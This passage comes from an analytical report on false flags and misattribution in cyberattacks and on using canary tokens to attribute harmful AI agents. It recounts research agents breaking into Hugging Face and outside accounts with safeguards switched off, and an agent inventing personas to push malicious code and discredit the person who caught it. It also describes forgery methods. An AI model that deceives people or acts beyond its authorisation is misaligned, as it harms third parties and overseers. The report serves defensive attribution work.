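| TV5Monde, 2015 | Supporters of ISIS | A group with no past, and links to Russian infrastructure | Probable, on circumstantial evidence |
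| Attacks on Polish and other banks, 2017 | Russian speakers | Mistranslated Russian | Strong on the authors' language, weaker on their identity |
| Turla's use of Iranian tools, disclosed 2019 | Iranian state hackers | Turla's servers controlling the tools, and its search for backdoors | Strong on the use of the tools, with no finding of an intent to frame |

**Invented groups.** The simplest disguise is an invented activist group. Lazarus did this repeatedly. The "Guardians of Peace" claimed the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and two unknown groups, the "New Romantic Cyber Army Team" and the "WhoIs Team", claimed the 2013 attacks on South Korean institutions. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade argue that these inventions convinced few people for long because real activist groups usually have a history. A group that exists only during one attack gives investigators nothing to follow, so they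 soon return to the obvious suspect.

The CyberCaliphate, which claimed the attack on TV5Monde, was more convincing because it had a short record of earlier attacks. From December 2014 it took over a New Mexico newspaper's mobile app, the US Central Command's Twitter and YouTube accounts, and Newsweek's Twitter account. But researchers found no trace of the group before that winter. The security company FireEye discovered that the website publishing data from TV5Monde was in the same block of internet addresses as servers Sofacy had used. Other researchers connected the registration details of the group's domain to Sofacy's domains. The registration details are probably stronger evidence, because neighbouring addresses can belong to unrelated customers. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade thought the CyberCaliphate could have remained a useful front if its operators had avoided a couple of small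 errors.

Suspecting a false flag can also mislead analysts. In 2015, a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army broke into Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry. Many researchers suspected Iran. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade suggested that it might be Sofacy again, partly because the group used a Russian email provider, a domain service and a range of internet addresses that Sofacy favoured. Many people make the same choices and anyone can copy them, so the case against Sofacy relied on the kind of evidence that they warn about in the rest of their paper. They admitted that they had no solid proof.

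In February 2017, the Polish security site badcyber.com revealed an attack that had reportedly hit more than 20 commercial banks, as BAE Systems' *Lazarus & Watering-hole Attacks* (2017) describes. Other evidence tied the campaign to Lazarus, but the malware's developers had planted Russian words in Latin letters as some of its commands. For example, "Nachalo" started a communication session, as Security Affairs' *Experts at BAE Systems found false flags in the Lazarus malware* shows.

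BAE Systems examined about half a dozen samples and found that some of the translations had changed the meaning of the words entirely. Its researchers, quoted by Softpedia, concluded that the authors were not native Russian speakers and that the language "appears to be a 'false flag'". The errors are good evidence against a Russian author but not evidence for a North Korean one, because speakers of any other language could have used the same online translator. A year later, SecurityWeek speculated that Russia might have framed Lazarus at the Olympics in return for this episode.

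A false flag can be as crude as a planted name. Duqu 2.0, an advanced espionage program discovered in 2015, contained the text "ugly.gorilla", the nickname of a Chinese military officer whom the US had publicly indicted the year before. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade considered Chinese involvement absurd, since parts of the program closely followed the structure of the original Duqu and Chinese developers would have needed the original's source code. They suspected that the nickname was meant to mislead inexperienced investigators who would search for it online and stop at the first result.

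A false flag can use a genuine item associated with another group. In 2015, an unidentified attacker targeted Peruvian institutions with malware that Kaspersky called TigerMilk. It was signed with a stolen digital certificate, a credential used to verify the origin of software, that had also signed Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The certificate had expired in 2010, so it could no longer help the malware get past security checks. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could imagine no purpose for it except to make investigators blame Stuxnet's makers. The malware was also clumsy and made infected computers unstable, which did not suggest an expert team. They never learned how the attacker had obtained the certificate.

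Turla, an espionage group with suspected links to Russia, used somebody else's malware to mislead investigators as it withdrew. In November 2012, one of its European victims became suspicious and began investigating without disconnecting the infected system. Turla noticed and installed Quarian, a rare piece of Chinese malware that communicated with servers in Beijing, then removed its own software. The investigators spent many hours on Quarian and assumed that a Chinese group had targeted the victim. Every clue they had was genuine, since the malware was Chinese and Turla did not control the Beijing servers. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade did not explain how they knew that Turla was responsible.

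The attackers known as Cloud Atlas appear to have aimed this kind of deception at researchers. When researchers ran samples of the group's malware to obtain the next component, they sometimes received an unrelated program with traits usually considered Chinese. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade believed that the attackers had checked their logs and recognised the researchers' computers. Researchers who relied only on that program would have been analysing planted evidence.

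**Borrowed tools and servers.** The most elaborate case, Turla's use of Iranian tools and servers, may not have been a false flag. In its *Advisory* (2019), the NCSC reported, with support from the US National Security Agency (NSA), that Turla had acquired two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus, which were very likely Iranian. Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's systems, copied its files and records of its operators' keystrokes, and used its control servers to send Turla's malware to victims.

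The evidence pointing to Iran was therefore authentic. Anyone who identified the tools or traced the control servers would have found a real Iranian operation, and Computer Weekly reported that the attacks appeared Iranian for this reason. Two observations pointed to Turla. First, in some cases a tool had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and a Turla server later connected to it. Making that connection required secret keys. Second, Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses, across at least 35 countries, for an Iranian backdoor. A log recovered from one of its victims marked likely finds with the words "MAY BE SHELL". Whoever installed the backdoors would have had less need to search so widely.

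The two agencies judged that the Iranians were almost certainly unaware of what Turla was doing. In their view, Turla used the tools and servers to meet its own intelligence needs, particularly in the Middle East, where both groups were interested in the same targets. The agencies did not accuse Turla of trying to frame the Iranians, though it may have welcomed any confusion about responsibility as a side effect. They were more guarded about Turla's origins. The NCSC called it "suspected to be Russia-based", while the NSA (2019) referred only to widespread reports of a Russian association.

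This case most closely resembles the theft of an AI customer's credentials. Checking that the vendor's records are genuine would not clear the account holder. An investigator would need to find a second party using the same access, as the NCSC and the NSA did.

### Why the forgeries failed

In most of these cases, the planted evidence conflicted with something the attacker had overlooked or could not change. The false Rich header in the Olympic wiper did not match the rest of the program. The CyberCaliphate had no history, and Turla had to search for backdoors that would have been its own if it were really Iranian. Investigators rarely exposed a forgery by examining the planted clue more closely. The Rich header was a perfect copy, the Stuxnet certificate was genuine, and Quarian was real Chinese malware.

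Attackers could have changed some of the conflicting evidence, but not all of it. The Olympic attackers controlled the whole wiper file, including the code that contradicted the header, so a more careful group might avoid their mistake. BAE Systems benefited from a similar lapse, because a fluent Russian speaker could have corrected the commands. The attackers did not control the copy of olymp.exe held by a scanning service or the registration records of old domains. Evidence held by outsiders should remain useful even against a forger who has learned from earlier mistakes. Logs on a victim's computer are less dependable, because an intruder can delete them. According to the US Department of Justice, the GRU officers designed NotPetya to delete such logs.

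Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade thought that an attacker's choice of victims was especially hard to fake, since it reflects real interests and conflicts. But they also described Wild Neutron, a group whose victims included law firms, Bitcoin companies, healthcare firms and a jihadist forum. They thought it might be working for several paying clients, in which case its victims would reveal little about who it was. The choice of victim can even help an attacker frame someone else, as North Korea was a believable suspect in an attack on South Korea, whoever had carried it out.

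Conflicting evidence is also of little use if nobody sees all of it. A company that protects computers may have only the malware, and an internet provider only the network traffic. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade warn that any one company's report is therefore likely to be incomplete.

Clearing the wrong suspect took less time than finding the right one. Kaspersky published its evidence against the Lazarus fingerprint about a month after the Olympic attack, long before the US and Britain publicly accused the GRU. Anyone falsely blamed by an attribution system would likewise not need to identify the real culprit to disprove the evidence against them, but someone would have to check that evidence. Kaspersky's researchers tested the fingerprint even though it matched perfectly, whereas an organisation with thousands of complaints to process might have accepted the match.

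### The false flags that nobody found

These cases can't show how often false flags succeed. An attack is recorded as a false flag only after someone exposes it, so a completely successful one stays on record as an ordinary attack attributed to the wrong party. Ten known cases would imply about 20 in total if investigators expose half of all false flags, but about 200 if they expose one in 20. The published cases don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

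The same problem affects the lesson about inconsistency. Exposed forgeries almost inevitably contain inconsistencies, because an inconsistency is usually what exposes them. These cases are good evidence that checking for inconsistencies can work, but they do not show that most forgeries contain one. An investigator who looks for an inconsistency and finds none has therefore not shown that the evidence is genuine.

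The published cases are probably unrepresentative in other ways too. They come mainly from security companies and governments, which have unusually wide access to malware and network records, and they concern attacks important enough to justify months of work. Smaller frauds against ordinary people or businesses rarely get that much attention. Attackers also learn from what researchers publish, as Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade noted in *Wave your false flags!*, a summary of their paper on Securelist. Methods that exposed one forgery may therefore work less well against the next.

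Turla's retreat in 2012 shows how easily a false flag can go undetected. The victim's investigators found Chinese malware and a connection to Beijing, and had no apparent reason to doubt either. If researchers elsewhere had not connected the incident to Turla, it might still be recorded as a Chinese attack.

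## Have AI companies or innocent users already been wrongly implicated?

Evidence has already pointed to AI companies and users who had nothing to do with the harm. But in the cases below, nothing published shows that anyone planted the evidence to make investigators blame those particular parties.

The wrong name can appear in the evidence even when nobody intends to frame anyone. Some attackers use a familiar name as camouflage to avoid scrutiny. Others borrow an identity by working through someone else's account, and the records correctly show that account. Errors happen when investigators, journalists or the public misread the evidence.

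Camouflage and framing can leave identical evidence. Asking whether the attacker needed an investigation helps distinguish them, because framing fails without one and camouflage works best when nobody investigates.

| Case | Who came under suspicion | Grade | How firm the grade is |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronWorm, June 2026 | Anthropic | Camouflage | Fairly firm |
| IronWorm, June 2026 | A developer whose credentials the malware stole | Borrowed identity | Fairly firm |
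| npm worm, August 2026 | Anthropic and GitHub | Camouflage | Fairly firm |
| Fedora, May 2026 | A contributor | Borrowed identity, if his account is true | Unresolved |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Users with exposed credentials | Borrowed identity | Firm, because OpenAI admitted responsibility |
| Reports on the Hugging Face attack | Modal and the maintainers of a security test | Error | Firm for Modal, second-hand for the test |
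| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Invented people | Camouflage | Firm |
| Cloudflare and Perplexity, 2025 | Perplexity | Error, according to Perplexity | Disputed |
| Linda Reynolds, 2024 | Reynolds and unnamed foreign states | Error | Fairly firm |

### Malware that signed as Claude

JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) describes malware that stole software developers' credentials and used them to spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and through projects on GitHub.

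JFrog, a software security company, found 57 malicious commits across nine GitHub organisations. A commit is a recorded change to a project's code, labelled with an author's name and email address. For every victim JFrog identified, the author's name was "claude", after Anthropic's AI model, with a matching email address.

The commit dates were also false. Some commits appeared to be four, seven or 13 years old, but GitHub's activity logs showed they had all arrived within the previous few days. Git, the software that records commits, accepts almost any date a user supplies. JFrog later confirmed that the malware copied the date of each project's last genuine commit.

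The same logs showed that a real developer's account had pushed the commits. The developer's name and profile picture matched those on the npm account that had published the infected packages. But JFrog concluded that the malware had stolen the developer's credentials, so an investigator who looked no further than the account details would have cleared Anthropic and blamed another innocent party. JFrog's conclusion fits the rest of the attack, in which the malware stole credentials and published under their owners' names. Records of a login from an unfamiliar computer would have strengthened the conclusion, but JFrog does not cite any.

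Most of the malicious commits were removed from GitHub shortly after JFrog found them, and the malicious npm release disappeared too. The clean-up was sensible, but it would have left less evidence for a developer who needed to prove their innocence a week later.

JFrog interprets the name "claude" as camouflage. Developers are used to AI assistants making small changes to their projects, so a new file from one might not attract attention. The malware also contained the names of the familiar automation tools Dependabot, Renovate and GitHub Actions, for use with a different kind of change, though JFrog never saw it use them. Matching the name to the kind of change suggests that the attacker was trying to avoid notice rather than frame Anthropic.

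The false dates also make a framing attempt less likely. They help hide a commit in a project's history, but they discredit it as evidence against Claude, which did not exist 13 years ago. Nothing in JFrog's findings suggests that the attackers wanted Anthropic to be blamed, and they may not have cared either way.

### The August worm and the "Verified" badge

On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used data-storage library, and released a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages. The worm's commits named "claude" as their author. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) tells developers to check their projects for commits with that author name and the message "chore: update config".

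Aguirre (2026) reports in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* that these commits carried GitHub's green "Verified" badge. The badge confirms that GitHub's own systems signed the commit, but a hurried reviewer could easily mistake it for proof that the named author wrote it.

The evidence for the badge is good but partly indirect. Aguirre decoded text inside the malware and found that it made commits through a GitHub service that signs them automatically. He warns that decoded text shows what a program can do, not necessarily what it did. According to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026), the security company SafeDep traced one malicious commit that definitely had the badge. But the false author on that commit was GitHub's automation bot, not "claude", and the attacker's other commits to the project were unsigned.

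WorkOS also cites the security company Aikido, whose monitoring showed "claude" commits arriving in other projects through the signing service. So some of them probably carried the badge, though the only commit with the badge traced in these accounts had a different name on it.

In the keyv project, the maintainer's previous 29 commits were all signed and verified. A reviewer who trusted only verified commits would therefore have rejected the attacker's unsigned commits but accepted the one with the verified badge.

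The worm used names from GitHub as well as Anthropic. Besides using the name of GitHub's bot, it could add an automated job called "Run Copilot", after GitHub's AI assistant. Aguirre and WorkOS interpret the names as camouflage. Aguirre thinks the attacker was exploiting developers' habit of no longer reading agents' commits carefully once they see hundreds of them. He, JFrog and WorkOS all recognised the name "claude" as false, which probably limited any damage to Anthropic's reputation.

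The worm also created about 1,300 repositories with the description "Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again", a reference to earlier npm worms. Aguirre points out that this shows only that somebody reused the label. The original group could be responsible, or someone else could have taken its tools and name. JFrog had noticed that IronWorm used the same commit messages as Shai-Hulud, so the shared "claude" signature does not show that one group was behind both campaigns either.

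According to Elastic Security Labs, the worm could create these repositories in its victims' own GitHub accounts and store stolen data in them. Anyone who found one would have seen a real developer apparently publishing stolen data.

Both worms looked for credentials to AI services, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Stolen credentials may be a more serious problem for attribution than the false signatures. Anthropic can check its logs and find that no session produced a "claude" commit. But if a thief runs an agent with a stolen key, the vendor's logs will correctly record the victim's account, and a canary search could lead to it. The published analyses document the theft of keys but do not describe anyone running an agent with them.

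### A disputed account at Fedora

In May 2026, a member of the quality team at Fedora, a Linux operating system project, noticed what he called "some kind of agentic AI system" working through a contributor's account. The system had been reassigning large numbers of bug reports to that contributor, according to the open-source news site It's FOSS. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, an article in the Linux news site LWN, adds that the system persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Fedora's installer.

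The team member set out his findings in a message copied to two of the project's mailing lists. According to Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*, he told the lists later that day that the contributor denied any involvement and said somebody had compromised his credentials.

If that is true, this is a case of borrowed identity, and readers of the lists learned the contributor's name before they heard his explanation. The bug tracker can't show who was running the agent, because it would record the same account either way. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges, which let it contain the problem without deciding whom to blame. This was reasonable in either case, because a stolen account can do as much damage as a dishonest contributor.

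### The search for the Hugging Face attacker

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the agents' vendor did not realise for a week in July 2026 that it was responsible.

| Date | Event | State of the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Attacker unknown |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | AI agents, but model unknown |
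| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI sees itself as a possible victim |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own test agents | No known connection to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI finds a likely connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | Public |

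Hugging Face avoided making a false accusation because it did not guess which company was involved in its first disclosure. OpenAI was running the agents itself, with some safeguards switched off for a test.

If someone had asked OpenAI at the time of the 17 July enquiry whether its models were responsible, it might honestly have said no. A search of customer accounts alone might not have found the agents, because they were part of internal research. OpenAI had received earlier warnings, however. Its staff had investigated unusual network activity on 27 June and linked it to agents in the same kind of test, but decided they did not need to stop the run.

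The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside service, which the report calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account in its investigation, along with the network name of an OpenAI server.

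The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because agents had found some of their credentials in public, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. OpenAI reported only that the match made a connection possible. The shared storage account and the server name made coincidence much less likely. These details came from two companies' separate records, and OpenAI could compare them with its logs of its agents' actions. OpenAI also had a strong reason to hope for a different explanation.

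An operator who wanted to stay hidden would not have made that call. The attribution took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure with both companies cooperating, so it is weak evidence of how long identifying a hostile operator would take.

### Users caught up in the attack

OpenAI's agents left evidence linked to several people who were not involved. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site, and shared them with other agents. From 9 to 13 July, agents used a customer's account at Organization 1 to store credentials and attack files. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to the internet, and sent traffic through it.

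The agents were trying to get access, storage and a route to the internet, and OpenAI's report gives no sign that they were also trying to shift the blame. The credentials were already public, so their use was weak evidence against the owners.

OpenAI also found that its agents had used six exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, one of them to set up a relay on the site. That activity came from a different research project, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting it to the July attack. Because OpenAI's agents used similar methods on the same site both times, an outsider could easily have mistaken the two events for one.

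Mistakes continued after OpenAI had come forward. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, recounts that on 28 July Modal said OpenAI's agent had also accessed its systems. The next day, Hugging Face amended its account to say that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". The agent had entered one customer's application but had not breached the platform it ran on. Nobody had accused Modal of taking part, but a reputation for weak security is also damaging for a cloud company.

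The name of the application on Modal caused another error. It was called CyberGym, after a set of security tests, while OpenAI's agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that ExploitGym's maintainers and their infrastructure were not involved. An unknown third party had set up the application and chosen its name, just as whoever labelled the "claude" commits had chosen that name. The application also exposed an entry point that the official CyberGym software does not have.

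### Agents that invented people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also lost control of agents in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts at a security challenge by seven models with internet access. In ten attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to win their approval.

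Reuters (2026) identified the person who caught it as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. After he posted a warning, the account that had submitted the code insisted it was harmless. A second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed. The agent controlled both accounts, so anyone reading the discussion would have thought two people disagreed with Demir.

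Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his suspicions with Claude, made by the same company as the agent's model, and stood by his warning. The project's creator rejected the code. Demir assumed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

The accounts of the incident do not suggest that Lena Brandt was a real person, so the agent did not implicate anyone by using her name. It tried to discredit Demir by presenting him as mistaken, but it did not blame him for the malicious code. The case is therefore closer to camouflage than to framing. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, which makes it harder to say what the agent intended.

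The incident also shows that several agents may use one account. An agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents in the test found and used them. An investigator who attributed everything under one username to a single session would have been wrong, but attributing it all to AISI would still have been correct because AISI was running every agent.

AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were far from independent. Counting attempts is fairer and gives nine of 43 for Mythos 5 and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these may not have been independent either, because later agents could build on what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also switched off the vendors' filters against cyber misuse, so the results do not show how often a customer's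 agent would behave this way.

Outsiders might never have learned who was responsible if AISI had kept quiet. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. None of the targets had noticed, according to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026).

### Whose crawler was it?

In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had listed and instructed all crawlers to stay away. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their contents. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, further requests came from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser, using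 internet addresses that Perplexity had not published as its own. It estimated this hidden traffic at three to six million requests a day.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of Browserbase, a company that runs automated browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, which would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's estimate. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web.

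Both companies could be partly right. Cloudflare's experiment is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that prohibited crawling, because their contents appeared in its answers. But a few test sites cannot show who sent millions of requests elsewhere. Cloudflare had to identify the sender of those requests from their technical traits, many of which customers of the same browser service may share. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when their classifier mistook Anthropic's browsing agent for OpenAI's.

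Cloudflare accused Perplexity of camouflaging its traffic, and Perplexity said Cloudflare had made an error. Neither company claimed that a third party had planted the evidence. Browserbase's customer records might show how much of the traffic was Perplexity's, but a website operator cannot see them.

### A senator and 37 bots

On 19 August 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted similar messages supporting Linda Reynolds, an Australian senator and former defence minister who was suing a former staffer for defamation. The messages read as if AI had written them. *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024) describes how they became national news within 48 hours.

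Hardly anyone saw the original posts, but screenshots, many with comments suggesting that Reynolds had paid for the campaign, reached hundreds of thousands of people. A small news outlet offered $5,000 for proof of who was behind it. Reynolds had to deny any involvement. Other coverage pointed to a foreign state, and some of it called that state the likely culprit.

Thomas, an analyst who investigates online influence campaigns, found no evidence for either theory. The same accounts had posted about Canadian and American politics, local government and other subjects in the news, often on both sides of an argument. One account would pose as a woman in Los Angeles in one post and as a Canadian in the next. Thomas thought somebody was probably preparing the accounts for sale as fake followers, and that the AI-written posts were there to make them look active.

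That explanation is also an inference, since Thomas could not see who had registered or paid for the accounts. But it explains the full range of posts, whereas the theory about Reynolds explains only a few hours of them. People who saw only the screenshots reasoned that Reynolds must have paid for the messages because they supported her, but the same reasoning would have implicated politicians in three countries.

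Thomas notes that credible attributions of social media campaigns usually come from the platform, which has internal data, or from law enforcement, which can demand it. The speculation about Reynolds began without an attribution from either. Her lawyer told the court in the defamation case that foreign state actors might be targeting her, and the judge said the posts merited "the description of an attack".

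## Can a canary point to the wrong party?

Linda Reynolds came under suspicion because of what some posts said, although no technical evidence linked her to them. A canary gives investigators firmer evidence, because a defender plants it and knows where it is. Security teams already use canaries to catch human intruders, and have found that an alert is good evidence that something used the canary but much weaker evidence of who was responsible.

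### Decoys that send an alert

A canary is usually a canary token, or honeytoken, which is a decoy file, link or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A defender leaves it where an intruder would look and gets an alert if anyone uses it. The security company Thinkst Canary offered nearly two dozen kinds through its free service (Krebs on Security, 2023).

The simplest kind of canary is a link. The service generates a unique web address, which the defender might put in an email with a tempting message. When any program requests that address, the service's server records the request and alerts the defender. According to Thinkst Canary, an intruder may trigger the alert without clicking, because some mail programs load images automatically and can request the address as soon as someone opens the email.

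Other tokens include a Word document that contacts the service when someone opens it, a payment card number that triggers an alert if anyone tries to charge it, and a pair of keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Thinkst Canary considers the AWS keys impossible to guess, so any use of them shows that they have leaked. It does not claim that the person using the keys took them.

Weinberg (2025), in *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution*, suggests that defenders could directly identify a thief who reuses decoy credentials. But he also expects some thieves to share or sell what they steal, and sees this as a chance to track the material further. The alert might then come from a buyer who never entered the defender's network.

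### What each field shows

Thinkst Canary's *Syslog Example Logs* includes a sample alert for a decoy link. The alert lists the time, a network address, a location (Cape Town), the visitor's software (Chrome on a Mac) and 214 earlier incidents from the same address.

The sample has two times about two minutes apart, one for the incident and one for the log entry that reported it. The gap can be longer for AWS keys. Their alerts first pass through Amazon's logging system, which can delay them by two to 30 minutes, according to Thinkst Canary's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*. An investigator who mistook the time the alert arrived for the time the key was used could be half an hour out. Neither time shows when the key was stolen, which could have been months earlier.

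The **network address** is at best that of the last machine in the chain, which may be a proxy, a VPN server or part of the Tor anonymity network. The sample alert has a field for each of these. A "false" in all three fields doesn't show that the address belongs to the person responsible, because the service can only recognise relays it knows about. The location is looked up from the address, so if there is a relay, the location is the relay's.

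Some tokens reveal even less because they work through the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A computer usually sends its request to a server called a resolver, which looks up the address for it. The alert then contains the resolver's address. In Thinkst Canary's sample, that address is 1.1.1.1, a resolver that anyone can use. The decoy PDF works this way, and Thinkst Canary's *Adobe PDF Canarytoken* offers only "a rough idea of the source".

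Some alerts include no address. If someone's use of a decoy AWS key reaches the alarm through one of Amazon's internal services, Amazon may report only the name of that service, as Thinkst Canary's *Alert Annotation* explains. Thinkst also checks several times a day for uses that Amazon's ordinary logs missed. Thinkst Canary's *What is this?* calls the resulting alert "pretty serious", because the intruder was probably skilled enough to avoid those logs. Such an alert is very strong evidence of a break-in, but it can establish only that somebody used the key, not who did.

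A program that requests a web page usually describes itself with a client name, such as a browser's name and version, but the sender chooses this text. Centinel Analytica's *Slackbot*, a guide to recognising the program that the messaging service Slack uses to fetch links, warns that "Anyone can send the same string." Slack publishes nothing that Centinel can check the visitor against, so Centinel reports the name but treats the source as unconfirmed.

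**User and computer names.** A few tokens collect the user and computer names from the machine itself. For example, Thinkst Canary's *Incident Objects* lists both among the details reported when someone runs a command that the defender has marked as sensitive. These names are more informative than a client name, but they identify a login rather than a person. Somebody else may have been using the login, as in Lin's example of the office worker Susan.

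### Alerts with innocent causes

Many programs follow links, open files and try credentials automatically. In a talk on decoy emails, OdieSec (2026) reported a three-month trial of 50 canaries in Outlook mailboxes. Of the three alerts, two were harmless and one was a real incident. Three alerts are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show why a defender has to investigate before accusing anyone.

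Security scanners are the best-documented cause. GitHub's secret scanner searches projects for credentials that developers have published by mistake, and tries anything that looks like an AWS key to see whether it works. Thinkst Canary's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that this sets off the same alert as an intruder using the key. Thinkst Canary describes the same problem with TruffleHog, an open-source tool that also finds and tests exposed credentials.

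Decoy documents have a similar weakness. WildFire, a malware analysis service from Palo Alto Networks, opens suspicious PDFs in an isolated environment to see what they do. If a PDF is a decoy, WildFire triggers an alert to the defender that someone has opened it. *Incidents*, Thinkst Canary's index of help pages, also has entries for products from Microsoft, Avast, McAfee and ServiceNow.

Thinkst adds a note to an alert when its source looks enough like one of these products. Customers can turn off alerts whose source resembles GitHub's scanner or TruffleHog. But Thinkst warns that a WildFire note "does not mean the event should be ignored".

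That caution makes sense for TruffleHog too, because both intruders and defenders use it. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes a real intruder who set off a decoy AWS key by running TruffleHog. An investigator who correctly identifies the tool cannot tell from that alone whether the person running it was protecting the company or attacking it.

Mail scanners can cause errors that implicate a particular person. In *Email Bots Logging Web Activity*, a post on an Adobe user forum, Adele_Miller (2017) complained that spam checkers were clicking every link in some of her company's marketing emails before delivery. The company's software recorded the clicks as activity by the intended recipients, who had not yet seen the emails, and its sales staff received false leads. The links were for marketing, but canaries work in much the same way.

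Link previews could also mislead a defender. When someone shares a link in Slack, Slackbot fetches information from the page to display beneath the message. Any request for a decoy link triggers an alert, so sharing the link should trigger one even if nobody clicks it. The IP address in the alert would then belong to Slack's system rather than to the person who shared the link.

A search engine's crawler should have the same effect if it follows a decoy link on a public page. But Thinkst's index of known causes does not list search crawlers, so there is less evidence that this is a common problem.

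### From alerts to vendor logs

Using a canary token causes a program to contact a server the defender is watching. The canaries proposed by Chocron and colleagues are instead text that enters the model's input, and the vendor later searches its logs for that text.

This avoids several of the problems above, because the vendor finds the account in its own records and does not have to rely on a network address or a client name. A proxy between the agent and the website does not affect the search. A conventional scanner that fetches the marked page does not affect it either, because the scanner does not pass the text to the vendor's model.

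A canary match does not establish intent, because a harmless agent may have read the same page as the harmful one. A match from a public page is weaker evidence than a match from a private conversation with the harmful agent, because many others may have read the page.

A canary is text, so anyone who sees it can repeat it, and a match does not show how the text got into a session.

Thinkst offers to add text to decoy documents that is meant to stop an intruder's AI agent from working. It warns customers to test this carefully, because using their own AI account could get that account suspended, which would penalise the defender instead of the intruder.

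False alerts can also give investigators the wrong time window. When investigators cannot message an agent, they depend on an alert to learn when it read the canary. If opening a file sends that alert, a security scanner could also trigger it. Investigators would then ask the vendor to search the wrong few minutes. The search would probably miss the harmful agent, and any sessions it returned would appear by coincidence or because an agent had innocently read the same text. Chocron and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

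### Which safeguards reduce which errors

The protocol includes five safeguards that bear on false attribution. No published study appears to have tested any of the five against deliberate framing.

| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh secret selection of signals | Matches with canaries from other investigations | Matches in other sessions that contain the marked text |
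| A narrow time window | Chance matches at unrelated times | Chance matches at the relevant time |
| Several signals at once | Matches on one common trait | Matches in innocent sessions that read the same text |
| Authenticated and audited requests | Searches by people with no legitimate reason to ask | Legitimate requests based on a mistake |
| Review before action | Penalties based on a match alone | Mistakes that the available records do not reveal |

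The authority keeps its chosen combination secret mainly to hinder evasion, and as a result nobody outside the investigation knows the combination before the authority plants it. Choosing a new combination for each investigation should also help to keep investigations separate, since searches for the wrong combination produced few matches. Secrecy gives less protection once others can see the marked text, particularly if the canary is an exact string that a reader can recognise.

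**Time window.** The authority centres the window on the moment the agent read the canary and adds a margin for queueing delays and clock differences. If the rate of chance matches stays the same, halving the number of sessions in the window should halve the number of innocent sessions returned. But a window that is too narrow might exclude the guilty session. Investigators using an alert therefore need to know whether its timestamp records the event or a later report, especially if the two could be half an hour apart.

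Requiring several signals to match is the best-supported safeguard against coincidental matches. In the messaging test, requiring three of five signals instead of two reduced the false-positive rate from 14.2% to 1.5%. It protects an innocent session that has read the marked text much less, because the session picks up all the signals together. Adding more signals could even make such a match look more convincing.

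**Authenticated and audited requests.** Authenticating and auditing search requests should deter people from using the system to look for an account without a good reason, and limits on the number of requests should restrict repeated attempts. An audit record could also let somebody check later which signals, time window and threshold the authority requested. But an authorised investigator can make an honest mistake about who read the canary, and verifying the investigator's identity will not reveal that mistake. Chocron and colleagues did not test these controls.

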